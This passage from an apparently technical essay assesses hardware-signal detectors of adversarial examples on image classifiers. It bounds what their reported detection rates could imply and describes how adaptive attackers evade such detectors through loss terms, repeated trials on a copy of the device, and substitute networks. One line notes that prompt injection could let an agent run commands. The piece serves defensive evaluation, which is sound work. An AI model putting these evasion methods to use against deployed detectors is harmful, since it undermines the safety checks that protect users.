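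The same plausibility test therefore applies to hardware detectors of adversarial examples. AdvScan missed 10 of about 90,000 attacks on CIFAR-10. These attacks presumably included FGSM at its largest tested ε of 0.1. If AdvScan caught *every* possible attack of that size almost as reliably, and its model classified 80% of clean images correctly, the theorem would imply that a classifier exists with nearly 80% robust accuracy at ε = 0.05. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 44% at almost the same distance. This gap is a good reason not to read AdvScan's result as robustness against every possible attack, which Paul and Zuzak didn't claim.

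The theorem gives no reason to doubt more modest claims. Suppose a detector catches half of all attacks with an ε of 8/255 and has a false-positive rate of 1%, on a CIFAR-10 model that misclassifies 10% of clean images. Adding these three error rates gives a robust accuracy of at least 1 − (0.50 + 0.01 + 0.10) = 39% at an ε of 4/255, where the best classifiers already reached about 79%.

### Attackers who know about the detector

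Detectors of adversarial examples have often failed against attacks designed specifically to avoid them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties the detectors relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in use.

An adaptive attacker usually adds the detector's score to the quantity that the attack minimises:

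$$J_t(x')+\lambda D(x')$$

Here J_t is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen label, D is the detector's score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker puts on avoiding an alarm. When the detector is itself a neural network, the attacker can compute the gradients of both terms and reduce them together.

Defenders can reply that hardware signals are much harder to optimise against, because nobody can calculate the gradient of a cache-miss count with respect to a pixel, and the count is noisy and varies between chips. Demme and colleagues similarly suspected that the variety of hardware and operating conditions would make it difficult for malware to evade detection, but they left the question for further study.

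The argument has some force, but an attacker may not need that gradient. The simplest alternative is to produce many adversarial examples, run them on a similar device and submit the one with the lowest score. If each example has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. An attacker who owns the device can do this in private and run each example 25 times to average out the noise, while the defender usually gets one reading.

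An attacker can also train a neural network to predict the detector's score from the image, then use that network's gradients to alter the image. If the detector checks whether the hardware trace matches the predicted class, the attacker could ignore the hardware and push the model's internal activations towards those of a genuine member of that class. A picture of a dog altered this way to be classified as a cat would produce more cat-like activations in every layer, so its hardware trace should also be more like a cat's. This would probably require a larger change to the picture, which might make the change easier to detect by other means.

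The malware studies show that evasion doesn't always require optimisation. Das and colleagues showed how an attack could trigger page faults to push an instruction count past a detector's threshold, and Kosasih and colleagues hid their attack in an ordinary program. In both cases, however, the attacker could run code on the machine. Someone who only submits a picture can't trigger page faults at will, which gives the defender an advantage. The defender loses that advantage if an injected prompt gets an agent to run commands.

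Existing tests of input detectors don't show whether a physical signal is harder to imitate than one an attacker can calculate. Paul and Zuzak's simulated attacker could only weaken the perturbation. Gan and colleagues tested Ptolemy against adaptive attackers, but Ptolemy reads activations, which an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate exactly.

A fair test could give the attacker an identical device and the detector's threshold, then report how often attacks succeed after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts on that device. Repeating the test with a different chip of the same type would show how much protection comes from differences between chips. If the attacker failed both after 1,000 attempts and with a trained substitute, the defenders' argument would have much better support.
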